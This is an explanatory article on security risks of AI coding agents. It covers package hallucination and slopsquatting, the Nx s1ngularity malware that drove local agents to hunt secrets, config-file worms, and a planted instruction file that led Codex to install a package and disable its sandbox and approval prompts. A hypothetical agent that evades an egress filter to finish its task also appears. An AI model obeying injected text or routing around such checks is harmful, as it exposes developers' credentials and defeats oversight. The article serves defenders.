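# Security of AI coding agents with access to networks and package registries

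## How a coding agent installs software and what it can reach

A coding agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) that runs commands, edits files and installs software in a loop to finish a programming task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. Much of what an agent installs comes as packages, which are bundles of reusable code that other programs download. Nearly all modern software depends on packages, and attackers have hidden malicious code in them for years. An attack that reaches its victims through software they trust and install is called a supply-chain attack. Coding agents change this problem because they now make many of the choices that a developer used to make, often with the developer's own access to files, passwords and networks.

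Coding agents are now common. JetBrains Research's *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, found that 90% used them at work at least weekly in May to July 2026, and 68% used them daily. JetBrains sells such agents itself. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) found lower daily use, 37% in April 2026, up from 14% a year earlier, but it asked about AI agents for any kind of work, and its respondents included students and academics.

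### The loop and its permissions

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a spreadsheet export to a company's ordering system. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agent handles such a request. The harness, which is the software around the model, sends the model the request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, such as a command to run. The harness runs any tool call, appends the output to the text so far and queries the model again. This loop can repeat hundreds of times in one task.

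The output of each command becomes part of the text the model uses to produce its next step. Error messages, web pages and package documentation enter that text in much the same way as the developer's request.

The agent also executes these commands, and on a developer's own machine it does so with the same permissions as the user, as NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out. NVIDIA's security team says such machines commonly hold keys for online services, cloud credentials, access tokens in project files, private keys for logging in to other computers, and source code. The agent needs almost none of this for the spreadsheet export.

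Vendors limit agents with sandboxes and approval policies, which OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* treats separately. A sandbox restricts which files, processes and networks a program can reach, and an approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask a person. By default, Codex on a developer's machine can write only inside the project folder and has no network access, so installing a package from the internet requires approval or a change of settings. By contrast, GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* describes the company's agents in a programmer's editor as acting under the user's identity, with no sandbox and unrestricted network access. Their security relies mainly on the user approving commands. Bolin notes that even in Codex, the sandbox covers only the built-in command tool, and any outside tools the user connects must enforce their own limits.

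### Choosing a package

The agent can write the spreadsheet code itself or use a package that already does the job. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) studied this choice in *YUL* by running 60 tasks three times each. The tasks asked for a feature without mentioning a package. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 declared the expected package in 146 of 180 runs. An agent declares a package by adding its name, usually with a version number, to the project's manifest, the file that lists what the project depends on. In 42 of the 146 runs (29%), the declared version was out of date. Most of these cases came from a kind of file for which no standard tool looks up the newest version, so the model wrote a number it recalled from training. An outdated version can contain flaws that its maintainers have since fixed in public. The researchers found no outdated versions for JavaScript and Python packages,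 where the agents mostly used tools that consult the registry.

At this step the developer trusts the model to recall the right package name and version. No credentials are involved yet. *Package security problems for AI agents* (2026), an essay on package management, argues that agents worsen old attacks on package names because they remove the chance for a person installing the package to notice something odd about its name. A colleague may still read the manifest when the agent submits its work as a pull request (a proposed change to a shared codebase), but by then the package has usually run on somebody's machine.

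Two studies of the same collection of pull requests give very different counts of how often agents add packages. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, found that only 1.3% of 26,760 pull requests by agents added a new package, with 2,128 additions in total. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, counted roughly 24,000 additions. They covered more programming languages and extracted the changes differently, which may or may not explain the gap. Neither count includes packages that an agent installed while working and then dropped. Singla and colleagues also found that agents picked versions with publicly known vulnerabilities in 2.46% of cases, compared with 1.64% for people, and that a fixed version already existed for most of the vulnerable versions the agents picked. The comparison is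 loose because the people and the agents may have had different tasks.

### From the package manager to the registry

To get the package, the agent runs a package manager, a program that finds, downloads and installs packages. JavaScript developers mostly use npm, and Python developers mostly use pip. The package manager contacts a package registry, a public service that hosts packages, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript (the program and the service share a name). The spreadsheet package will probably depend on other packages, which may have dependencies of their own, so one request can install dozens of packages.

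A developer who installs a package also trusts the strangers who publish its dependencies. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) counts everyone with publishing rights to any package in that dependency network as a possible route for an attack. Some registries offer provenance, a signed record of the source code and build system that produced a package. This record helps expose a swapped file, but malicious source code can also have a valid record. Some teams add a cooldown, a rule against installing package versions published less than a set time ago, in the hope that somebody else will spot the bad ones first.

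Downloading private packages requires a password, but downloading public ones does not. If the developer publishes packages, the same machine may also hold a token that allows new releases. Few people read the list of package names that scrolls past during an install. When an agent runs the install, that list goes to the model, and a person sees it only by opening the log.

Many companies place an artifact repository between their machines and the public registries. This internal server stores the company's own packages and keeps copies of public ones. When it fetches public packages on request, engineers call it a package proxy. It works well with an egress filter, which controls the outbound connections a program or machine may make. Such a filter often uses an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations or packages, and refuses everything else. If the artifact repository is on the list,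 the agent's machine can install packages without general access to the internet.

The arrangement also moves trust onto the server. Developers trust it to deliver the right package, and its operators trust the machines that connect to it to request only packages. A package proxy makes network requests on behalf of others, sometimes to places the agent cannot reach and with credentials the agent does not hold. It can be vulnerable to server-side request forgery, a class of flaw that lets someone make a server send network requests its operator did not intend. Keeping the server up to date helps against flaws its maker has found and fixed, but not against a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker when somebody first exploits it.

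Operators decide how carefully to guard such a server based on their threat model, a description of who might attack a system, what attackers can do and what must be protected. If operators assume every machine inside the company will use the server as intended, their threat model leaves out a machine that probes the server for weaknesses.

### The install script runs

An install script is code in a package that runs automatically during installation. Many are harmless, such as those that compile a component for the user's machine. The script inherits its permissions from the package manager, which inherits them from the agent. On an unprotected laptop, the agent has the developer's permissions, so the script can reach all the keys and tokens on NVIDIA's list, though probably nobody at the company has read its code.

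According to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), version 12 of npm runs the install scripts of a project's dependencies only if the user explicitly allows them. Older accounts describe npm as running these scripts by default. The change reduces the risk but does not eliminate it, because the package's ordinary code still runs as soon as the agent tests the new export.

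*Package security problems for AI agents* (2026) argues that a developer might notice a suspicious script in the terminal output, but an agent repairing a build will not. An approval prompt offers limited help because it shows the user the command that starts the package manager, not the script inside the package. According to NVIDIA, once an approved command starts another program, the agent's application can neither see nor control what that program does. NVIDIA therefore recommends that the operating system enforce the limits.

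People also stop reading the prompts, a habit that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed. A high approval rate proves little, because most commands are harmless, so the company also ran an experiment in which it replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Paid testers caught it 13.6% of the time, though they were working in a test environment and had less to lose than on their own projects. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the prompts with an automated check. Stack Overflow describes agents at work as still mostly monitored. Both accounts can be true, because a developer may follow what an agent is doing and still approve an install without scrutiny.

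### After the agent has finished

The agent tests the export and opens a pull request. This normally starts the build pipeline (often called CI/CD), the automated system that tests, builds and releases software. The pipeline reads the manifest and installs the package again on a different machine. That machine may hold credentials for publishing the company's software, which makes it a more valuable target than many laptops. It runs unattended, so the pull request review is probably the last chance for a human check, and many pipelines start before that review.

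Some agents run entirely in the cloud. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex starts with a setup phase that installs the packages the customer specified, with access to the network and any secrets the customer has configured. The system then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline unless the customer enables network access. This protects the secrets from a misled agent, but an install script that runs during setup still has access to both the secrets and the network.

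### Three ways of going wrong

The US standards agency NIST asked for public comment on agent security in January 2026. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) separates attacks on a model, through hostile data or tampering, from the risk that an uncompromised model behaves in a way that threatens security. That second risk can be divided further into mistakes and harm the agent does in pursuit of its task. Each possibility can arise in the spreadsheet job.

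**The agent makes a mistake.** It recalls the wrong package name or picks a version with a known vulnerability. In a 2025 talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair, Matin gave the example of an agent that installs a malicious package without intending harm. An attacker may well have planted the package, but nobody directed the agent to it.

**An outsider steers the agent.** The usual method is prompt injection, which means placing text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The text might be in the spreadsheet package's documentation or in a comment on the project. Willison, who coined the term, explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that language models cannot reliably weigh instructions by where they came from, because everything reaches the model as one sequence of text. NVIDIA considers prompt injection the primary threat to coding agents.

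**The agent pursues its task by harmful means.** For example, the egress filter might block a package that the export needs, and the agent might look for a way around the filter. No attacker is involved, and the developer did not ask the agent to bypass the filter. In this context, NIST mentions specification gaming, which means meeting a goal as literally stated but in a way its author did not want.

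Checking package names and versions can catch an agent's mistakes, and a scanner can look for planted instructions. But when an agent uses harmful means on its own initiative, there may be no bad package or hostile text to find. The remaining defences are to limit what the agent can reach and to have people or software monitor what it does.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison's phrase "lethal trifecta" names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data by prompt injection: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The attacker places instructions in the untrusted content, and an agent that follows them reads the private data and sends it out. Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents this theft. Willison doubts that filtering out hostile text is enough, because a filter that stops 95% of attacks still fails against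 someone who can keep trying, and advises users to avoid combining all three.

GitLab uses the same phrase but replaces outbound communication with autonomous action without approval. Its version covers damage as well as theft, since an agent can delete things without sending any data out. Neither version quite fits a malicious install script, which is ordinary code and doesn't depend on persuading a model. But the same three ingredients still determine how much an attacker can steal.

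Installing a package supplies two of the three at once, because the agent must connect to a server and brings back material that strangers wrote. The third, private data, is already on most developers' machines. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists prompt injection and the loss of code or secrets among its reasons for keeping the cloud agent offline by default, but an offline agent cannot fetch a package that nobody installed beforehand. Developers who want agents to choose their own packages have to allow some network access, and security then depends on how narrow that access is and what it connects to.

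## Package names that language models invent

When an agent picks a package for a job such as the spreadsheet export, it often starts from a name that the model recalls from training. Sometimes no package has that name. Language models produce text that is probable given their training data, so they can invent a plausible package name just as they can invent a plausible book title. Researchers call this package hallucination. It becomes a security problem when somebody registers the invented name and publishes malicious code under it, an attack called slopsquatting. *Slopsquatting meets Dependency Confusion* (2025) traces the word to an April 2025 conversation between the essay's author and developer Seth Larson, although researcher Bar Lanyado had described the attack in 2023.

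### The first large measurement

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models for *We Have a Package for You!*, a paper presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. Fourteen models wrote both Python and JavaScript, and two wrote only Python. Half the prompts were questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the other half from the descriptions of popular packages.

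It is hard to tell which packages a piece of code needs, because an import line names a module, and the package that supplies the module may have a different name. The researchers therefore took package names from three sources. They read any install commands in the output, but only 7% of the output contained one. They also showed each model its own code and asked which packages the code required, and separately asked which packages the original task would require. They compared every name with complete lists of the packages on PyPI and npm from 10 January 2024, and counted a name as invented if it was missing. A malicious package already on the lists would have counted as real, so the researchers describe their rates as a lower bound.

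The 16 models generated 2.23 million package names, of which 440,445 (19.7%) were invented. The average rate of invented names was 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, and 21.7% for the open models, which anyone can download and run. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. These figures are out of date because newer models have replaced all 16.

### Why it matters that names recur

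An invented package name does little harm if nobody has registered it. The package manager can't find the package in the registry, so the installation fails. *PackMonitor* (2026) lists the effects on an automated workflow as failed builds, disrupted deployments and time spent on debugging. An agent will usually read the error and try something else.

The danger comes from names that a model invents repeatedly. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name recurred in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. An outsider who sees a recurring name can expect other people's agents to request it too, and can register it first. Registration is free, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews first-time uploads.

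Most of the invented names were not misspellings of real ones. Only 13.4% of those in Python were within two characters of a real package's name, so a check for misspellings would miss most of them. Another 8.7% were real JavaScript packages that the model suggested for Python.

Registries can see which missing packages people ask for, because their servers record failed requests. Those records could help a registry block the names before an attacker registers them. The records would be just as useful to an attacker, and *Slopsquatting meets Dependency Confusion* reports that people have started calling them "toxic waste".

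The same essay suggests that a model may also have seen the names of companies' internal packages in leaked code. If an attacker registers such a name publicly, a badly configured package manager inside the company may fetch the public package instead of the private one, a known weakness called dependency confusion. The essay calls this combination speculative and reports no documented case.

### Newer models and agents

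In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) repeated the experiment with the same prompts on five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek, released between October 2025 and March 2026. In the November 2026 version of the paper, 3.6% to 5.0% of package names were invented, depending on the model, and 2.2% to 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented name. DeepSeek's open model was no worse than the commercial ones, so the wide gap of 2024 has closed among leading models. Rates are now higher for Python than for JavaScript, the reverse of the earlier result.

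The leading models appear to have barely improved on GPT-4 Turbo, but the comparison is loose because Churilov took names from install commands and import lines, whereas Spracklen and colleagues got most of theirs by asking the models. Small counting decisions also affect the rates considerably. Earlier versions of Churilov's study gave rates of 4.6% to 6.1%, partly because they counted correct import lines as invented packages. Checking each name against the live registries and removing those import lines cut every model's rate by about a fifth.

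Weaker models still invent many package names. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small, and found that on average 24.7% of the Python package names they generated were invented. A Qwen model with about 1.5 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, invented nearly half of its package names. People who run a small model on their own computer may therefore face rates similar to those of 2024 or worse.

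Spracklen and colleagues found that 81% of invented names were each produced by only one model. Churilov found 104 names that all five models invented. An attacker who registered one of these names could reach users of several companies' products. More than half of the 104 differ by one character from the name of a registered package, and four are in a part of npm's namespace that an organisation controls, so outsiders cannot register them.

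None of these results cover agents that can look up packages. Churilov excluded such agents and notes that retrieval could eliminate the problem for them. The closest experiments gave models information about real packages before they answered. In the study of eight models, this cut the average rate for Python from 24.7% to 11.5%, but Sharma and colleagues report that it helped in only 18 of the 32 combinations of model and language.

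A live query should do better, because the registry is the definitive record of which packages exist. In Sharma and colleagues' own experiment, agents often made such queries without being told to. For Java projects, Claude Opus 5.5 consulted the main registry before writing the manifest in 24 of 30 runs, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 14 of 30. The tasks were built around the most downloaded packages, which models are presumably least likely to misname, so the experiment offers little evidence on how often these agents invent names. It does show that the habit is easy to override, because Claude Code complied when the researchers told it to add a nonexistent package without checking the registry.

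Looking up a name in the registry also has a limit that better models will not remove. Once an attacker registers an invented name, the lookup succeeds and the agent no longer gets the error that would have stopped it. Spracklen and colleagues rejected simply comparing names with a list of existing packages for this reason.

### A worked example

Suppose the spreadsheet job grows until the agent has to choose ten new packages. If each name has a chance *p* of being invented, the chance that all *n* names are real is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one invented name is therefore

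1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a model invents each package name independently at the old average rate for commercial models, 5.2%, the chance that at least one of ten names is invented is 1 − 0.948^10, or about 41%. Churilov's rates of 3.6% to 5.0% give a chance of 31% to 40%.

The formula is accurate only if every name carries the same risk and one invented name doesn't make another more likely. In practice, invented names probably cluster in certain jobs. Spracklen and colleagues found higher rates for recent topics, and an agent working with an unfamiliar tool may get several names wrong at once. If the same number of invented names is concentrated in fewer jobs, more jobs have none, and the chance that a typical job has at least one is below 41%.

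An invented package name causes harm only if several other conditions are met. An attacker must have registered the name with malicious code before the agent requests it, and the registry must not yet have removed the package. The agent must then install the package, with no allowlist blocking it. Finally, the code must run somewhere that holds data or credentials worth stealing.

Churilov measured how often invented names are registered. Of 2,282 such names, 25 (about 1.1%) were registered within roughly six months. If every invented name were equally likely to be registered, a job with ten new packages would include a registered invented name about 0.6% of the time. Only one of the 25 is known to have carried malware, although Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others. Researchers and defenders also reserve names, so a registration is not necessarily malicious. However,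 a determined attacker would choose the names that recur most often, so an average over all names understates the risk from such an attacker.

The list of names that all the models invented became public by mistake on 30 April 2026 and stayed up until November, which let Churilov test whether attackers would use it. In that time, 1 of the 104 published names was registered, compared with 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, a rate of about 1% in both cases. There was no rush to exploit the list, but with so few published names, the study could have detected only a large increase, to about 10%.

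### Cases in the wild

In the best-known early demonstration, described in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Bar Lanyado put 2,500 programming questions to several models, which repeatedly recommended a nonexistent Python package called huggingface-cli. Lanyado published a harmless package under that name in January 2024 and counted 30,000 downloads in three months. The downloads show real demand for the name, but not how much of it came from models. Hugging Face had a real tool whose command was also huggingface-cli, so some people may have guessed the package name themselves.

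A 2026 case involves agents more directly. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, was searching public code for packages that people mentioned but nobody had published, and found one npm name, react-codeshift, in 237 GitHub repositories. Eriksen explains in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that the name looks like a blend of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

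Eriksen traced every copy to a single change to one repository on 17 October 2025, which added 47 skills, or files of instructions for an agent to follow when doing a particular kind of task. A language model had written them, apparently without human review, and at least two included instructions to run the nonexistent package. Others then copied the repository. About 100 copies kept the file in its original place, one user put it into more than 30 projects, and somebody translated it into Japanese. No major project was among them. The count of 237 therefore reflects repeated copying of one invented name, whereas Spracklen and colleagues measured models inventing the same name anew.

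Eriksen registered the name on 14 January 2026 with an empty package, which harmed nobody. It had about 74 downloads on the first day, which is normal for a new npm package because automated scanners and mirrors fetch everything. Such downloads usually stop after a day, but these continued at one to four a day, which Eriksen attributes to agents following the skill files. That is plausible, but the numbers are tiny and download counts do not show who or what downloaded the package.

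The skill files also weaken the protection that better models offer, because an agent that would never invent the name itself may still follow a written instruction to install it. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) considers attackers who use invented names to claim public resources other than packages and plant instructions in them, which would make slopsquatting a route for prompt injection.

Someone published a malicious npm package under one of the names in Churilov's study after the models had suggested it, and npm removed the package. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had already been used for malware. It is unclear whether the attackers chose any of these names because of language models, since attackers were registering misleading names long before these models existed. None of these accounts identifies a victim who lost data through an invented name. Agents can also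 register unused names themselves, as Anthropic's Claude did when it published a package during a security test.

### Real packages in bad versions

An agent can get a package's name right but its version wrong. If the version does not exist, the installation fails, and an outsider cannot exploit the error by publishing that version, because only the package's maintainers can publish new ones. If the version exists but has a publicly known vulnerability, the installation normally succeeds. The finished program may then contain a flaw that attackers already know how to exploit, even though nobody planted it.

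Reports about AI and packages often group invented packages with vulnerable ones. In *State of Dependency Management 2025*, a report from the security company Endor Labs, Plate and Compagna (2025) found that only one in five dependency versions recommended by AI coding assistants was safe, while 49% had known vulnerabilities and 34% did not exist. SDCExec's *80% of AI-Suggested Dependencies Contain Risks* explains that "safe" means neither invented nor vulnerable, which fits the 17% that remains after subtracting the other two figures.

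The headline figures of 49% and 34% are the upper ends of their ranges. SDCExec gives 44% to 49% for vulnerable versions, depending on the model. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author has also written with Endor Labs, describes a test of the code editor Cursor with three models, in which between 15.5% and 33.7% of recommendations were invented. It calls these package hallucinations, while Plate and Compagna describe them as hallucinated versions. Endor Labs' *Hallucinated Packages* adds to the confusion by listing the 34% beside the 19.7% from Spracklen and colleagues. Treating 34% as the share of names open to slopsquatting will overestimate that risk.

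Endor Labs also sells software that checks dependencies, so it has a commercial interest in its report's recommendation to connect security tools to coding agents and its finding that tools improve safety threefold. Some independent evidence comes from Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026). In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, they gave ten models 1,000 Python tasks from Stack Overflow and asked them to state package versions. Of the tasks where a model did so, 37% to 56% included at least one version with a known vulnerability. Most of these vulnerabilities were public before the model's training data ended, and different models chose the same old versions. Asking the models to be careful made no meaningful difference, but giving them external version limits reduced the problem substantially.

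These results count a whole task if it contains even one bad version, so they aren't directly comparable with Endor Labs' 49%, but they make that figure believable for models that produce versions from memory. They don't show how serious the flaws are in practice, since a program may never use the vulnerable part of a package.

Agents working on real projects seem to do much better. Singla and colleagues found a rate of 2.46%, about a twentieth of Endor Labs' figure. They counted changes submitted to popular projects, where the agent could run a package manager and existing files often constrained the choice. Even there, agents introduced more vulnerable dependencies than they fixed (924 versus 826), while people fixed about three times as many as they introduced (1,975 versus 659). The agents' mistakes were also harder to undo. In 37% of cases the nearest fixed release was a new major version,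 which may break existing code, compared with 13% for people.

How the agent gets the version number probably explains much of the gap between these studies, since most of the outdated versions in Sharma and colleagues' experiment came from the model's memory. However, looking up the version doesn't always prevent an outdated choice. In one run, DeepSeek saw the newest release of a database package but chose a much older one "for predictability". In other runs, both agents picked old versions because the newest would not work with the rest of the project.

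The newest version of a real package isn't always the safest, because it may be malicious if an attacker has taken over the package. A team with a cooldown on new releases would refuse to install it.

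## The Nx attack and later malware aimed at developers' agents

On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular build tool for JavaScript projects, on npm. These were versions of the real package, so checking the name would not have helped an agent or a developer. *S1ngularity*, Strumpflohner's post-mortem for the Nx team, puts the package's installs at about 6 million a week. The attack became known by the same name, which comes from a label the attackers put on the stolen data.

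### How the attackers got in

The attackers first exploited an injection flaw in Nx's build pipeline, which caused the pipeline to run an outsider's text as a command. The flawed step also had more permissions than it needed. The Nx team had removed this step from the project's main branch soon after learning of the problem, but believes an outdated branch still contained it. The attackers used the flaw to steal Nx's npm publishing token, which let them release packages without going through Nx's own release process.

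Fluid Attacks' *GHSA-cxm3-wv7p-598c nx* reproduces the Nx team's security advisory, which lists 19 malicious versions of eight packages. The first appeared at 6:32 pm Eastern time, and most were gone from npm by 10:44 pm, a little over four hours later. Two supporting packages stayed up until 6:20 the next morning, nearly 12 hours after publication, although Strumpflohner gives four hours for all of them. If Nx's installs were spread evenly over the week, about 140,000 would fall in a four-hour window. The number of infected machines was probably much lower, because projects pinned to an older version would not have fetched a new one.

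These times apply only to the public registry. An artifact repository that had fetched a bad version could keep serving its own copy, so the advisory told companies to delete any bad versions from products such as Artifactory and Nexus.

Some developers received the malware without requesting any package, because Nx Console, the Nx team's extension for the code editor VS Code, installed Nx automatically. According to the timeline in Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*, the team discovered this at 3:33 am on 27 August and released a version without the feature five hours later.

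### What they took

According to Wiz's *s1ngularity*, an install script in the malicious versions searched the computer for GitHub and npm tokens, private login keys and cryptocurrency wallets. It then uploaded what it found to new public repositories under the victims' GitHub accounts. GitHub helped take these repositories offline, but Deepwatch, a security company, says the data was public for hours and in some cases days.

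Strumpflohner gives no number of affected accounts. TAG Security's catalogue entry, *The Nx s1ngularity Attack Leading to Credentials Leak*, counts at least 6,700 private repositories that the attackers made public. One account can own many repositories, so this figure is a poor measure of the number of victims. Safety dates the start of these exposures to 28 August, when the attackers began logging in with stolen GitHub tokens. npm had removed every malicious version by then, but this did not cancel the credentials already stolen.

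The Nx team could tell that the malicious packages were not its own because they lacked the provenance record that its pipeline attached to every release. npm still installed them because it did not require one. Nx has since replaced its stored publishing token with credentials tied to its build pipeline, and a person must now approve each release. Nx Console also checks provenance before it runs the latest version of Nx. A one-day cooldown on new releases would have kept teams that use the package from installing any of the 19 malicious versions, which were all removed within a day.

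### Using the victim's own agents

By 2025, attackers had long used install scripts to steal credentials. The new part was that the script also looked for the Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q command-line agents on the victim's machine and tried to run them with instructions to find sensitive files. It used documented modes that let the agents work without asking the user for approval.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) classes this as a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that somebody else misuses. Nobody had tampered with the models. The attack also differs from the usual prompt injection because the attackers' instructions arrived through the same channel as the developer's own requests, rather than hidden in a document. A filter that looks for hostile text in web pages or files would therefore have missed them.

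There is little evidence on how well the agents complied. Strumpflohner writes only that the malware "attempted" to use them. Deepwatch reports that the models' safeguards blocked some requests, which implies that others went through, but it gives no rate.

It is also uncertain whether the agents gave the attackers any advantage over a script. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* (2025) argues that they did, because an agent can solve problems as it searches, while a script follows fixed rules. For example, an agent might recognise a password file with an unusual name. (Okta also dates the attack to mid-September and attributes it to phishing, both of which contradict Nx's account.) However, most of the credentials the attackers wanted are stored in standard places that a script can search reliably. A script also works on machines that have no agent and, unlike an agent, cannot refuse the task.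 Strumpflohner does not separate what the agents found from what the script found, so the benefit may have been small.

The case matters to defenders even if the agents contributed little, because any other program running under a developer's account can turn the agent against the developer. Choosing a trustworthy model and keeping hostile text away from it does not prevent this. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recommends isolating processes, using approval rules that other programs cannot bypass, and giving agents access to fewer credentials.

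### Worms and configuration files

The Nx attackers had to publish the bad versions themselves. A worm automates this step by using the publishing tokens it finds on one machine to insert itself into the packages that its victim maintains. Other developers install those packages and the cycle repeats, so the attack can grow much larger. Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings From Recent Npm Supply Chain Compromises* (2025) counted more than 500 affected packages across three attacks by the end of October 2025, of which only eight were from the Nx attack. A single wave of the Mini Shai-Hulud worm later hit 314 packages, according to SafeDep's *s1ngularity nx Build System Compromise*.

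By February 2026, worms were also altering the settings of AI assistants. Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Attackers Are Targeting AI Coding Tools* (2026) cites the security company Socket's analysis of a worm named SANDWORM_MODE. The worm registered malicious tool servers, which are programs that give an assistant extra abilities, in the settings of Claude Desktop, Cursor and Windsurf. Those servers used prompt injection to make the assistant collect login keys, cloud credentials and npm tokens. Like the Nx attack, the worm used the victim's assistant to search for secrets, but its malicious settings stayed in place after the first infection.

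The Miasma campaign, which SafeDep treats as part of Mini Shai-Hulud, used agents in a simpler way. Many editors, agents and package managers read configuration files in a project folder, and some of those files can contain a command that runs when a developer opens the folder, begins an agent session, runs tests or installs dependencies. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* (June 2026) found that Miasma used seven such files, for Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor, VS Code and three package managers. All seven started the same program, which searched for credentials and uploaded them to public GitHub repositories.

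SafeDep traces five of the seven files to a single change in one public project. The change carried the name of an automated account and looked like a routine dependency update. The campaign affected 121 repositories.

The software around the model runs the command in these files as a normal feature, much as a package manager runs an install script. The model does not decide whether to run it, so training a model to refuse malicious requests offers no protection. Most of the tools do ask once whether the user trusts the folder. SafeDep says developers click through this question without reading it and gives no figures, but the claim fits the approval habits that Anthropic measured. Miasma's credential search was also ordinary code, which suggests that these attackers saw no need for an agent's judgement in that step.

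### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

Agents also read instruction files, which contain plain-language directions for working on a project. These files cannot run anything by themselves, so an attack that uses one works only if the model follows the instructions. On 22 October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described such a file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. It looked like a long set of ordinary engineering guidelines, but one section contained instructions for OpenAI's Codex to install a malicious npm package. Forever Security, which sells software that monitors agents, says its product blocked the install before any code ran.

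Nobody knows how the file got there. The company points out that a website can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click, and it built a page to demonstrate this. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that the news site BleepingComputer tried the page and found that Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking by default, while Brave asked first. The test confirms that the route exists, but not that an attacker used it against the customer.

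It is also unclear what harm the package would have done. David notes that the known malware in that npm campaign targets Windows, but the planted file relied on a macOS component.

In Forever Security's tests, Codex ran the malware in more than 90% of attempts. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, explains that most of these runs used a harmless stand-in, and that the researchers ran the real package once, on an isolated virtual machine. Codex follows an instruction file only in a folder it trusts, which includes Downloads once the user has worked there. Following the planted text, Codex also turned off its sandbox and approval prompts and changed settings that apply to every later session on the computer.

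The researchers wrote a different file for Claude Code that presented a malicious settings change as part of a company's internal network setup. The change sent the agent's requests, along with the user's login token, to a server the researchers controlled. Claude Code made the change about half the time. The researchers found Claude harder to fool, but the two products' rates cannot be compared fairly because the files differed in wording and aim. Criminals have since tried something similar. *Fake Web3 Accelerator Uses npm Packages to Spread Malware* (The Hacker News, October 2026) reported npm packages that installed malware on Windows and macOS and also redirected agents' requests to the attackers' services.

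Forever Security's rates come from the company's attacks on its own setup. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026), a more systematic academic study, tested nine agent configurations on small projects whose setup files contained a misleading package name, with 120 runs per configuration covering 40 packages. The agents tried to install the attacker's package in 91 of the 1,080 runs, or about 8%. In 68 of those 91, the agent flagged the problem, but only after the install command had run. With a real malicious package, the warning would have come too late, because the install script could already have caused harm.

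The gap between 8% and 90% probably comes more from the attacks than from the agents. The model can notice a wrong name in a setup file, whereas the planted guidelines presented the install as a normal part of the job. Markovic reports that a short, bare request to install the package gets refused.

Forever Security says that about half of its customers run an agent in the Downloads folder. Its customers are companies, so this seems to mean that about half of the companies have at least one employee who does so, which is far less than half of all developers. The company also argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because agents are meant to follow instruction files. That seems too strong, since an agent could ignore instruction files in a folder that websites can write to, or refuse to change its own settings when a file instructs it to.

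### Extensions and plugins

Developers add agents to their editors as extensions and give the agents new abilities through plugins and skills. Like packages, these add-ons come from outside publishers through a marketplace and run with the user's permissions. Snyk recounts an early case involving Cursor, in which a malicious programming-language extension cost one developer about $500,000 in cryptocurrency. The extension had more than 50,000 downloads before its removal, but no other victim is known.

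Marketplaces responded to such risks by pinning, or recording an identifier for the exact reviewed version of a plugin, and the agent should install only that version. On 17 September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* disclosed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI requested the pinned version but never verified that they had received it. Anyone who controlled a plugin's repository could substitute different code, and the agent would still report a correct installation.

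The remedy is to compare the installed code with the pin and stop if they differ. Only the agents' makers can add this check, because the agent fetches the code. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 21 September that Anthropic and OpenAI had released fixes and that Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had not. Google did not plan to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the tool.

AIR calls the flaw "zero-click" because the victim does nothing at the moment of attack. But the victim must already have the plugin, and the attacker must control its repository. Gaining that control may not be hard, since AIR had earlier reported takeovers of the repositories behind 925 skills, which together reached 134,000 agents. AIR sells a competing marketplace, so it has a commercial interest in these numbers, but the vendors' fixes confirm that the check was missing.

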